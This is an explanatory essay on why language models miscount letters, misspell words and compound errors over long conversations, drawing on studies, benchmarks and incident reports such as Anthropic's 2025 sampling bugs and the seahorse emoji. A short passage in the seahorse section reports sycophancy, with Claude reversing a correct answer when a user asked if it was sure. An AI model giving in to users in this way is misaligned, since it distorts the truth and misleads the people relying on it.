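The tokenizer could still be indirectly to blame. A model that rarely meets words as strings of letters gets little practice at counting letters, and showing it the letters when it is asked to count does not make up for that. Xu and Ma found some evidence that practice matters. When they trained Llama 3 further on letter-counting questions, its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 70.4% with the same tokenizer. The training answers included worked reasoning, so part of the gain may come from a habit of reasoning first. The skill did not carry over to similar tasks. Accuracy fell from 74.6% to 64.4% at counting all the letters in a word, and from 57.8% to 35.0% at counting distinct letters.

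Reasoning before answering worked much better, bringing GPT-4o close to 100% on all four tasks. Models trained specifically on code could write Python programs that solved the tasks perfectly, yet failed when they had to answer in words. They had learned a correct procedure for counting letters but did not carry it out when they answered directly.

Newer models that reason at length still have this problem. *SubTokenTest* (2026), a benchmark of practical tasks that depend on the characters inside tokens, found that large reasoning models partly overcome it, but only by generating a very large number of tokens. It also found that smaller models did badly.

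### Which words models get wrong

Uzan and Pinter instead left the words unchanged. They drew 175,000 strings of four to ten characters from a large text collection and turned them into questions for seven models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Two tasks involved counting, and two involved finding the position of a letter. They then calculated how strongly accuracy correlated with various properties of the word. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and a negative correlation means that accuracy tends to fall as the property increases.

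| Task | Average accuracy | Correlation with word length | Correlation with number of tokens | Correlation with length of the token holding the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count a given letter | 77.3% | −0.21 | −0.05 | does not apply |
| Count the distinct letters | 48.0% | −0.38 | −0.14 | does not apply |
| Find the first occurrence of a letter | 43.6% | −0.19 | 0.00 | −0.23 |
| Find the last occurrence of a letter | 32.4% | −0.19 | −0.04 | −0.15 |

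The number of tokens made almost no difference when models counted a given letter. How often the letter occurred mattered more. Accuracy fell as the correct count rose, with an average correlation of −0.31, and models tended to count too few. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found something similar on a related spelling task. In five Qwen models with the same tokenizer, errors depended on word length, and the number of tokens had a significant effect only for words of five or six letters.

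Token length did matter for finding a letter. For GPT-4o, the strongest model in the test, no other property correlated more strongly with accuracy on either position task. This makes sense if models learn which letters a token contains better than the order of those letters. To count the Rs in "berry", a model needs only to know how many Rs that token contains, but to locate the first R, it needs the order of the letters and the length of every token before it.

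The weak correlations for counting do not rule out the tokenizer as a cause, however, because a comparison between words can only detect causes that affect some words more than others. If tokens hid the letters of every word to about the same degree, they could cause many errors without producing any correlation. The results are evidence against the more specific idea that models miscount because of the number of tokens in a word.

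### How far models can count

Removing the words gives a cleaner test of weak counting. In May 2026, Dai and Fan introduced a measure called Stable Counting Capacity in *Counting as a minimal probe of language model reliability*. They gave 126 model variants a row of identical items, such as "a, a, a, a", and asked how many there were. This task requires no knowledge of spelling, and the separators keep the items apart.

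The test used progressively longer rows. At each length L, the model received 16 rows with random lengths between 0.8L and 1.2L. It passed if its average error was less than 5% of L, and then moved on to a larger L. At L = 100, for example, the rows had between 80 and 120 items, and the average error had to be below 5. The model's capacity was the largest L it passed.

In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, a revision of the same study, Dai and Fan (2026) replaced the ladder with a stricter test on 205 models. Each model had to give the exact number of items in rows of 1, 2, 3 and so on. The capacity, now called counting capacity, is the length up to which a model answers correctly more often than not. The median was 50 items, and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning. Newer models are not always better. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 620, while Claude Opus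 5 reached 179 without reasoning and 132 with it.

These limits are surprisingly low for models that can take in a million tokens, but a model that can count 50 items in a row has enough capacity to count the three Rs in "strawberry". Low capacity therefore cannot by itself explain the familiar errors on letter tasks.

The best evidence for the weak-counting account is another experiment in the revised study, which is closer to the letter task. Dai and Fan mixed the target item with other items, much as the Rs in a word are mixed with other letters, and had six models with public weights answer immediately. Accuracy fell to between 10% and 48%, even though the counts were well within the range the same models could handle when all the items were identical. So picking out certain items and counting them in a single pass is hard for these models even when no letters are hidden inside words.

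The form of the items also affects how far a model can count. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89 when commas separated the letters and 19 when section signs (§) did. To see whether tokens were responsible, Dai and Fan compared 16 models on 11 combinations of item and separator. Differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in counting capacity (on a logarithmic scale), and differences between the combinations for 6%. Within a model, the number of tokens per item explained about 1% of the variation, though it explained about 20% in the six models with public weights.

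Dai and Fan tested 77 models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in capacity was zero, which seems to contradict Xu and Ma. The results are compatible because the tasks differ in what a model can write down. A word such as "seventeen" is short and has several different letters, so a model can copy it out, number the letters and keep its place. In a row of 200 identical items, a note such as "80 so far" does not show which item was the eightieth. Dai and Fan give this explanation, and it fits their finding that models with reasoning did well on other long tasks in which each step could be named.

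In the May version, Dai and Fan compared counting to using a limited number of fingers and argued that complex problem-solving competes for the same internal resource. In the revision, they found only limited support for this. When they repeated the experiment in two models, only one kind of extra task per model reduced the capacity by more than the control tasks did, and in one model that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

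### The pull of the likely answer

A count can also go wrong because some numbers are more common in text than others. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) argued that models trained to predict the next word will do better on tasks whose right answer is likely text, even when the task has a single correct answer that doesn't depend on likelihood. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, on 11 tasks, among them counting, sorting and simple ciphers.

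GPT-4 decoded a cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. When it had to reverse the order of a list of words, its accuracy was 97% for likely sentences and 53% for unlikely ones. In one example, it counted correctly when the answer was 30 but not when it was 29, a number that appears much less often in text.

Bayes' rule shows how this could happen with letters:

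P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

The last term is how common the answer is before the model takes the particular word into account. Suppose the model's information about the letters of "strawberry" favours "three" over "two" by 3 to 1, but "two" is five times as common as an answer to such questions (both figures are invented). The combined odds are then 5 to 3 in favour of "two". If the information about the letters were better, say 20 to 1, the combined odds would be 4 to 1 in favour of "three". So how common an answer is should matter most when the model's count is uncertain.

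The models that McCoy and colleagues tested are now old, and their accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest. But models from 2026 show signs of the same pull towards common numbers. Dai and Fan found that once models lose count of a long row, many of their answers are round numbers that keep recurring, whatever the true length. Some of the other errors look quite different. For instance, Gemini 3.7 Flash was often wrong by exactly 100, as when it answered 197 for a row of 297. Since 197 is not an especially common number, the model seems to have lost a hundred while keeping the rest of the count.

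In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) looked for this pull inside small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They asked 10,000 questions about how often a letter occurs in a word, split equally among the answers 1, 2 and 3. The models had to give their answer in the first token they generated. Most scored close to 33%, the same as random guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models that had only been pretrained nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. After post-training, most of the models alternated between "1" and "2".

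To find out whether the models had the right answer internally, Datta and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the count from the activations. At the word's last token, the classifier was right more than 80% of the time in most layers on words it had not been trained on, even when the model's own answer was wrong. They then worked out what the model would have answered if it had stopped at each layer. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the last layer alone made the default answer about 30 percentage points more likely.

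If this is right, information about the letters survives tokenization and the model loses the count later. One reason for caution is that a classifier can find information in the activations that the model never uses. Dai and Fan could also read the count from the activations of the six models they examined, but changing the readable value at the final token did not change the answer. Another reason is that Datta and colleagues' models are small, with at most 9 billion weights, and had no chance to spell the word out.

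Models can be affected by how familiar a whole question is, as well as how familiar a number is. By November 2025, the leading models could answer the "strawberry" question, but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows them failing on slight variations. Gemini gave a wrong answer when an extra R and a parenthesis were added to "strawberry". The paper also presents screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that companies had trained their models on the question itself. These few examples were chosen because the models got them wrong, so they don't show how often models fail on such variations.

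### The "blueberry" trials

An informal experiment in August 2025 gives a better idea of how often models fail. After GPT-5 was released, users reported that ChatGPT found three Bs in "blueberry", which has two. Many commenters blamed the tokenizer and said that language models could not count letters. A programmer tested this by asking ten models the question 274 times each, with default settings and no special instructions. The models included three versions of GPT-5, two Claude models and two Gemini models. He also asked each model 100 times how many Rs are in "strawberry".

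Every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the "strawberry" question correctly every time. Most of them also got "blueberry" right every time, even without separate reasoning. The clear exception was GPT-5 Chat, which often said three. The programmer got the same poor results when he sent the question directly to GPT-5 Chat, so the fault was not in the software that chose a version of GPT-5 for each ChatGPT user. OpenAI's chief executive said that software had broken down at the time.

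All ten models read text as tokens, so tokens alone cannot explain why one model failed so much more often than the rest. The trials also disprove the claim that language models can't count letters. Tokens could still contribute to the errors, because some models may have had more practice at working around them.

The likely-answer account plausibly explains why the model answered "three". "How many Rs are in strawberry?" had been famous for a year, and its answer is three. A model that had learned this answer too well might repeat it when asked about a different letter in a different berry. Nobody has shown that this happened in GPT-5 Chat. One could test it by asking about fruits and other words with the same number of repeated letters, and checking whether "three" is especially common for the berries.

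In its wrong answers, GPT-5 Chat usually stated the number first and spelled the word afterwards. Sometimes the spelling led it to correct the number to two. At other times it misspelled the word in a way that favored its first answer, and once it wrote "blueberrby", which does have three Bs. Spelling the word letter by letter helps most before the answer, because the context does not yet contain a wrong number.

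### The public failures of 2026

In May 2026, Google's AI Overviews also miscounted the letters in "Google", "Gemini", "journalism" and "Armaan". Each time, it counted two of a letter that the word does not contain.

A default answer explains the repetition in AI Overviews' wrong counts better than a lack of information about the letters. If it had no such information, we might expect a wider range of wrong numbers. People rarely ask how many times a letter occurs in a word that doesn't contain it, so "zero" is probably an uncommon answer in training text, and "two" a common one. The small models of Datta and colleagues similarly fell back on "1" and "2" after post-training.

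The other well-known errors fit this pattern. Chatbots have said two for the one L in "Google", two for the three Rs in "strawberry", three for the two Bs in "blueberry", and both two and three for the four Es in "seventeen". The true counts range from zero to four, but the wrong answers are always two or three. A bias towards typical answers would produce this result by making low counts too high and high counts too low. The evidence is suggestive at best, because users and journalists pick out the funniest errors, and counts this small have few plausible wrong answers.

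"Seventeen" is harder to explain by hidden letters. In September, ChatGPT's voice assistant spelled the word aloud and still insisted that it had three Es. By then it had the letters, or at least their sounds. (A voice model may process speech directly, so its spelling might not be in the context as written letters.) It had also already said "three", and a model can become more likely to repeat a wrong answer once that answer is in the context. The repeated E adds to the difficulty. Uzan and Pinter found that models make more errors, and usually count too few, when a letter occurs many times.

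This case reveals little about the best models of 2026. The assistant claimed that GPT-6 had answered, but according to the OpenAI employee, GPT-Live-1 had answered alone. The error shows what a weaker model does when it answers straight away, as models did in most of the letter-counting experiments.

### Which account fits which finding

The hidden-letters account fits best when a model must find a letter's position, because accuracy drops as the token containing the letter gets longer. It can also explain why spelling a word out before answering helps so much. It does not easily explain why some models still miscounted when Xu and Ma gave them single-character tokens, and it cannot explain why GPT-5 Chat did so much worse on "blueberry" than other models that also read tokens.

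Weak counting explains the failures with visible letters. The most direct evidence is Dai and Fan's mixed rows, where the models could see every item but could not pick out and count the right ones in a single pass. But weak counting does not explain why a model that reliably finds three Rs in "strawberry" would find three Bs in "blueberry". The likely-answer account better explains that error and the repeated "two" from AI Overviews, although its support there comes from a handful of cases rather than a controlled experiment.

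The likely-answer account also depends on the other two. A common answer can replace the model's own count only if that count is weak, which may happen because the letters were hard to retrieve or because the model counted them badly. The most probable explanation for a typical letter-task error therefore combines all three accounts: the tokenizer gives the model only indirect access to the letters, the model has one pass to count them, and it gives a familiar number when its count is weak.

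All of these causes operate in training or in the activations, so a user cannot tell from the conversation which one was decisive. That the tokenizer hides the letters is a reasonable explanation when a model puts a letter in the wrong place. It is an incomplete explanation for a wrong count, and probably a false one if the count stays wrong after the model has correctly spelled out the word.

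## Slips: errors on what a model usually gets right

When Claude wrote "contribuves" for "contributes" in March 2026, it was not answering a question about letters, so the explanations for miscounting do not apply. Chance probably played a part, as the user who reported the error concluded, but the model must also have given the wrong token enough probability to be chosen.

A model can write a common word as a single token, which leaves no room for a typing error. To misspell "contributes", it has to write the word in pieces. Suppose that the software draws the fragment "contribu" instead of the whole word, and that the model then computes these probabilities for the next token (the figures are invented, and Claude's real tokens may differ):

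| Next token | Resulting word | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| tes | contributes | 98.5% |
| ted | contributed | 0.9% |
| tions | contributions | 0.55% |
| ves | contribuves | 0.03% |
| all others | | 0.02% |

With these probabilities, the software would complete the fragment as "contribuves" about three times in 10,000.

### How small chances add up

If each token has a chance ε of producing a misspelling, and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one misspelling in a text of n tokens is

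P = 1 − (1 − ε)^n

| Length of text | Risk of 1 in 100,000 per token | Risk of 1 in a million per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens (a long answer) | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 tokens (a novel) | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 tokens | over 99.9% | 63% |

In practice, the risk varies from token to token, because a model is much more likely to go wrong in the middle of a rare name than on the word "the". But the average number of misspellings in n tokens is still n times the average risk per token. If that risk is one in a million, a company's models that write a billion tokens a day would make about 1,000 misspellings a day, while most users would go months without seeing one.

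Researchers have no good measurement of how often frontier models misspell words in ordinary prose. If the user had read a million tokens of Claude's writing and found one error, the true rate could still plausibly be anything from one in 40 million tokens to one in 180,000. A proper study would run a spelling checker over many millions of tokens and exclude names, quotations and deliberate misspellings. It would need about three million tokens without an error to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million.

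### Temperature and cut-offs

Developers have two common ways to make bad draws rarer. One is to lower the temperature, T. By the formula for sampling, the ratio between the probabilities of two tokens is

p(bad) / p(good) = (ratio at T = 1)^(1/T)

In the example, "ves" is about 3,300 times less likely than "tes" at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 it is about 11 million times less likely, and at 1.5 only about 220 times. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks "tes".

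The other way is to discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Anthropic described its method, top-p sampling, in its September 2025 postmortem on serving faults. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the most likely ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and draws only from those. In the example, "tes", "ted" and "tions" add up to 99.95%, so either threshold would remove "ves", and chance alone could never produce "contribuves".

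This makes the user's diagnosis incomplete. If Claude still ran with a similar cut-off in March 2026, "ves" or its equivalent must have passed it, so the tokens ranked above it together had less than 99.9% of the probability. The model's prediction must have been unusually spread out at that step. This may be because training text mostly presents "contributes" as a whole token, so the model has had little training in completing it from a fragment. The preceding text could also have made an odd spelling more likely. In either case, the model's activations or its context would be part of the cause, and the random draw would only have decided whether the error appeared this time.

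If someone had asked Claude about the word, the misspelling would have been in its context, and Claude could have recognised it from reading it. Claude could not have had access to the draw, which happens outside the model, but its activations might still contain some sign that it had favoured a different ending. Anthropic could find out whether it had by running the same text through the model again and checking the probabilities at that step.

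### Easy questions, asked many times

Other slips are easier to measure than misspellings because a researcher can ask an easy question repeatedly and count the failures. An early attempt, *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), looked for the hardest set of questions on which a model makes no mistakes. Its mathematics sets range from single operations to high school problems. The sets have 100 to 274 questions, too few to detect rare slips. A model that answers 200 questions perfectly could still have an error rate of 1.5%.

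In November 2026, researchers at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a test that repeats its questions (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It has 544 questions, some about text and some about images. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

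The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The researchers asked each model every question six times, without web search or code. On the strict score, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly four times each, so one wrong answer in 16 is enough to fail.

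The top five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. All five reached 100% on a lenient score, which requires at least one success in four attempts, but they averaged 85.8% on the strict score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest strict score, at 92.4%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

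The lenient scores suggest that the top models have the ability these questions need but do not use it every time. These errors resemble slips, but the risk of error seems to vary between questions. Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts. If its errors had been independent and equally likely on every question, it would have passed only 0.978^16 of the families, or 70%. It passed 92.4%, so its errors must have been concentrated in some families. A model that was wrong 30% of the time on ten of the families, and never on the other 126, would get almost exactly Astra's two scores.

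Whether such a model failed on a given attempt would still depend on chance, but the model would have a specific weakness that made failure likely. An error rate of 30% on a few questions calls for a different remedy than a misspelling once in a million tokens, because a developer can find those questions and train the model on similar ones.

Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. Faisal reports that mistakes about positions, directions or paths make up 31% of the total and miscounted objects another 23%. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning before the answer helped much less with images than with text. This would make sense if the model had missed a detail in the image, because reasoning in words cannot supply a detail that the activations lack.

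The scores do not show how often models fail on everyday questions, because an original question entered the exam only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The researchers also chose questions on which a failure would look absurd. Two of the five models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so the selection may have slightly favoured OpenAI's newer models. LSDI's *Google lancia Humanity's First Exam, un test per l'affidabilità degli LLM* (2026) adds that the exam is Google's own and that results Google publishes are not an independent assessment.

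People also make mistakes on these questions. According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The strict score requires getting every question in a family right, so the raters' average on it could not have been higher than 90.8%, which is below Astra's 92.4%.

A model that miscounts the mugs has no record of its other attempts, so it cannot determine from one conversation whether it fails on this question once in a thousand attempts or once in three, unless its activations indicate how close the decision was. The person running the exam can count the failures across many attempts.

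### Faults outside the model

The software that runs a model can also output a wrong token when the model predicted the right one. This seems to have happened in one of the three faults that affected Claude in August and September 2025.

Claude's models are too large for one chip, so Anthropic spreads each of them over tens of chips. The software must compare numbers held on different chips to find the most likely tokens. In December 2024, engineers noticed that on TPUs, a type of chip designed by Google, the software occasionally dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so different steps sometimes ranked different tokens as the most likely.

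A simplified example shows how rounding can do this. A 16-bit number of the kind Anthropic used would store a probability of 0.9873 as about 0.9883. If one step records 0.9883 as the highest probability, and the next step looks for a token that reaches it using unrounded numbers, the best token gets excluded because its probability is only 0.9873.

The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they believed they had found the root cause, so they rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround. This exposed a second bug. To save time, the software used a shortcut called approximate top-k to find the most likely tokens. The shortcut was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens, which hardly matter. But for certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together, it returned completely wrong results, which the workaround had been hiding.

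In the invented "contribu" example, dropping "tes" leaves the remaining tokens to share all the probability. The chance of "ted" rises from 0.9% to 60%, that of "tions" to 37%, and that of "ves" from 0.03% to 2%. If the software applied the cut-off to these new figures, "ves" would pass at either threshold.

Finding the bug took weeks. Users had complained about Claude's answers since early August, but the first complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic's benchmarks did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The bug also appeared only intermittently, depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

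Engineers first saw the bug in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. User reports about Opus 3 then matched the same bug. Anthropic added Opus 3 to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September and reversed the change for that model the same day. It could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too. Engineers also isolated the fault in a short program that gave correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic then switched to an exact method of finding the top tokens, which by that time was only slightly slower.

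On 2 September, Anthropic reversed the setting that had put Thai and Chinese characters into English answers. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its checks on new software. It began to correct the routing of requests on 4 September. By then, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, its programming tool, while requests were being misrouted had sent at least one message that went to the wrong type of server.

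The compiler fault shows a limit on what any model could report about its own errors. With perfect access to its activations, a model could report that it had favoured "tes" when the text says "ves", which would mean that something had happened after its own computation. It could not report whether the software had dropped the best token or an unlucky draw had picked a bad one, because the activations would be the same in both cases. Several strange tokens in the same answer would point to a fault, but a reader could notice those too. To identify the bug, someone had to compare many requests and run the code on different hardware.

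Anthropic fixed these faults about six months before "contribuves" appeared, and no evidence connects the word to a new one.

### The seahorse emoji

There is no seahorse emoji, but in 2025 users discovered that asking ChatGPT for one could set off a long string of wrong emoji and corrections. In an exchange that one user posted, Claude 4 produced a unicorn, noted that it was a unicorn, tried again with an octopus, and then concluded that the emoji probably did not exist. When the user asked if it was sure, Claude claimed that there was one after all and produced a wave and a seal.

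The failure begins when a model hallucinates that a seahorse emoji exists. *llms and the seahorse emoji*, a blog post, quotes the programmer Theia Vogel, who suggested two reasons for this. Many people wrongly remember a seahorse emoji, so the claim that it exists may be in the training text. Its existence is also a reasonable guess, since many other sea animals have emoji. Someone proposed a seahorse emoji, but the proposal failed in 2018.

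A false belief about emoji does not explain why the model writes a horse or a fish and then rejects it. To find out why, Vogel used a method called the logit lens to look at what the model would have predicted at intermediate layers, much as Datta and colleagues did for letter counts. The predictions included "sea" and "horse" together with the beginning of an emoji. The model was apparently assembling a seahorse emoji the same way it would assemble a real one.

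The assembly fails at the last step. *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, another blog post, quotes an explanation by Brian Huang. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of numbers, w. The model compares this list with its final activations, h, by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results:

z(i) = h · w(i)

This gives the token's score, and a token scores highly if its list resembles the activations. Suppose the activations had only three entries, with the value 1 for "sea", 1 for "horse" and 2 for "emoji" (real lists have thousands of entries, and few have such a clear meaning):

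| Token | sea | horse | emoji | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seahorse emoji (does not exist) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| horse emoji | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| fish emoji | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| the word "seahorse" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A seahorse emoji would easily be the most likely output if the vocabulary had one. Because it doesn't, the horse and fish emojis tie as most likely, and the software picks one at random. The wrong emoji is then in the context, where the model can recognize it as a horse or a fish. If the model still treats the seahorse emoji as real, it tries again and fails the same way.

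Futurism's *In Its Confusion* attributed ChatGPT's behaviour to sycophancy, a readiness to distort the truth to give users a satisfying answer. That could help explain why Claude changed its answer when the user asked if it was sure. Sycophancy does not explain the horse and fish emojis, since offering an emoji and immediately rejecting it would not satisfy the user.

A model's repeated failures to produce a seahorse emoji are not slips, though its corrections make them look like slips. Trying again or lowering the temperature usually gets rid of a slip, but neither can produce an emoji that doesn't exist. The model could avoid the error by saying that there is no seahorse emoji, a fact it could have learned in training.

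In the posted exchange, Claude also explained its error, saying that there might be a seahorse emoji that it was "not correctly recalling or displaying". This is partly right, because the model did fail to turn its prediction into the matching symbol, but it gets the reason wrong. An outside reader would have made the same guess from the wrong emoji in the conversation. The model's prediction is compared with the available tokens only after its last layer, and none of them match. Only the token that the software then draws enters the context, so the model has to write an emoji before it can detect that it is the wrong one.

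## The view that earlier text causes the error

Some researchers blame earlier text in the conversation for errors that look like failures of knowledge or skill. A wrong seahorse emoji, for example, stays in the context after the model has rejected it, and everything the model writes next depends partly on it. The same is true of an invented citation, a miscounted letter or a remark the user made an hour ago. If these researchers are right, both the user and the model can read part of the cause, and a chatbot that says "the long conversation primed me" may be correct.

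### How earlier text reaches the next token

A model moves information from earlier tokens to later ones through an operation called attention. At the current position, it computes a list of numbers that works like a search request. It compares this list with a similar list at every position so far, which gives each position a score. The formula that turns token scores into probabilities (with T = 1) then turns these scores into shares of attention. The shares add up to 1, so a higher score for one position leaves less attention for the others.

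Suppose that the context contains one fact that answers the question, with a score of 6. Irrelevant tokens score 0, and statements that resemble the right fact but are wrong score 5 (all these figures are invented, and each statement counts as one position):

| Other text in the context | Attention on the right fact |
|---|---|
| 100 irrelevant tokens | 80% |
| 10,000 irrelevant tokens | 4% |
| 100 irrelevant tokens and one similar statement | 62% |
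| 100 irrelevant tokens and four similar statements | 37% |

Real models have many such units, called attention heads, in every layer. Training can make the right fact score high enough to stand out among a million tokens, so a long context does not necessarily cause errors.

Some attention heads, called induction heads, copy patterns. They find an earlier place where the current token occurred and raise the probability of the token that followed it. If the context already contains "seventeen has three Es" and the model has just written "seventeen has" again, these heads make "three" more likely, whether or not it is right. Copying also helps a model keep to a format, spell an unfamiliar name the way the user did, or pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt.

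### Four effects and how to tell them apart

Priming is the influence of earlier text on what a model writes next, whether or not that text is relevant or true. For example, a conversation about sailing might make nautical words more likely in an answer about something else. Sinha and other researchers use the term "self-conditioning" for cases where a model's own earlier errors make further errors more likely. A long context can also cause errors through dilution, where the model gives less attention to relevant facts because of the other text around them. A model that has already answered a question may also repeat or defend its answer to stay consistent with it.

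An experimenter can separate these effects by changing one thing in the context and leaving the rest alone:

| Effect | Cause in the context | Change that should make the error rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Priming by topic or style | Text on a certain subject or in a certain manner | Replace it with equally long text of another kind |
| Self-conditioning | Errors in the model's own earlier output | Correct the errors and keep everything else |
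| Dilution | The amount of text around the relevant facts | Cut the irrelevant text |
| Pressure to stay consistent | The model's earlier answer to the same question | Remove that answer |

In ordinary use, these effects occur together because, by the fiftieth turn, a conversation is long, mostly about one subject, and full of the model's own statements, some of them wrong.

### Long texts and near misses

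Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested dilution in 18 models. The researchers hid one sentence in a long text of either essays or scientific papers and asked a question that only this sentence answered. They kept the sentence and the question the same while testing eight text lengths and 11 positions for the sentence. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the sentence had less in common with the wording of the question. The position of the sentence made no notable difference.

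They also added distractors, which were sentences on the same subject that did not answer the question. One question asked for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, and the right answer was to write every week. A distractor gave a college professor's advice to write every day. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop was larger in longer texts.

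The distractors made the question harder for both Claude and GPT models, but Claude models often replied that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. The difficulty led to a hallucination only when a model was also inclined to guess.

Chroma works on retrieval, which means selecting a few relevant passages for a model to read, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long contexts fail. The models it tested date from mid-2025 or earlier. Still, the design isolates the effect of length well, because nothing else about the question changed.

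It is less clear whether the topic of earlier text matters. When Chroma hid sentences among essays, models found them more easily if they were about a different subject from the essays, but among scientific papers the subject made almost no difference. This experiment measured how well models find a sentence, whereas a chatbot that blames priming by topic is usually claiming that text about one subject changed its answer about an unrelated one. To test that claim, an experimenter could ask how many Es are in "seventeen" after a long conversation about chess, after an equally long one about tax law, and in a new chat. If the error rate differed between the two long conversations, priming by topic would be the likely reason, but if both raised it equally, the subject would not matter.

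### When one error leads to the next

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied self-conditioning with a simple task. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the user named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested were almost perfect on the first turn.

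If a model were 99% accurate on every turn, its chance of having made no errors would fall below one half after 69 turns. For Qwen3-32B, the best of these models, it fell below one half within 15 turns. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% would produce this result, but that is well below the model's near-perfect start, so its accuracy must have declined along the way.

Carrying a wrong total forward does not fully explain the decline, because Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. If the total should have been 37 but the model had said 40, and the next word was worth 5, then 45 counted as correct.

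To find out whether length or earlier errors caused the drop in accuracy, the researchers rewrote the model's side of the conversation. When all its earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length caused some of the drop. When they put more wrong answers into the history, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, even though the number of turns was the same. This is the strongest evidence for self-conditioning, because the researchers controlled the errors directly.

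Larger models did better with long histories, but not with histories that contained errors. Three models with more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but got worse as the history contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models learn to write the most likely continuation of a text. After a page of mistakes, another mistake is a likely continuation, and larger models are better at continuing patterns. The researchers connect this with a 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues on how hallucinations snowball.

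Removing earlier turns from the context reduced the problem, as one would expect if the earlier text was a cause. Telling models to check their answers did not fully solve it.

### Tasks that arrive in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied conversations in which a user explains a task bit by bit, which is more common than asking a chatbot to keep a running total. They took 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving arithmetic problems, and split each into several pieces. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

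In one problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour. A model that answers at this point will say three hours. Then the user adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes. Jay now gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours, so the model has to change its first answer.

Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39% lower when instructions came in pieces over several turns than when they came all at once. Models given all the pieces in a single message kept 95% of their original performance, so splitting the instructions had removed little information. Performance fell even when the conversation had only two turns.

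Most of the loss was in reliability. Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times and compared a model's best runs with its worst. The best runs were only 16% worse than those with complete instructions, but the gap between best and worst more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. Setting the temperature to zero nearly closed this gap for GPT-4o when it had complete instructions. In conversations, GPT-4o still had a gap of about 30 points, probably because a small difference in an early reply changes the context for every later one.

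A further test suggests that earlier conversation can lower a model's performance even once the model has all the information it needs. At the end of some conversations, the simulated user repeated all the pieces of the task in one message. GPT-4o then solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 59% without the reminder. It solved 91% when it received the same list with no conversation before it. The 14-point difference between 77% and 91% is probably due to the earlier text. Laban and colleagues found that models answered too early, filled gaps with assumptions, and relied too heavily on their own earlier answers.

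Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute this diagnosis in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that the loss comes mainly from a gap between what the user means and what the model takes the user to mean, so incomplete requests cause more of the loss than the model's own earlier replies do. They report that a method aimed at this gap greatly reduced the loss.

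One way to decide between these explanations is to keep the user's messages and change only the model's replies. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* with five models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. All five still did worse when a task came in pieces, with losses ranging from 0.137 for Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B on a scale from 0 to 1. They then replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again.

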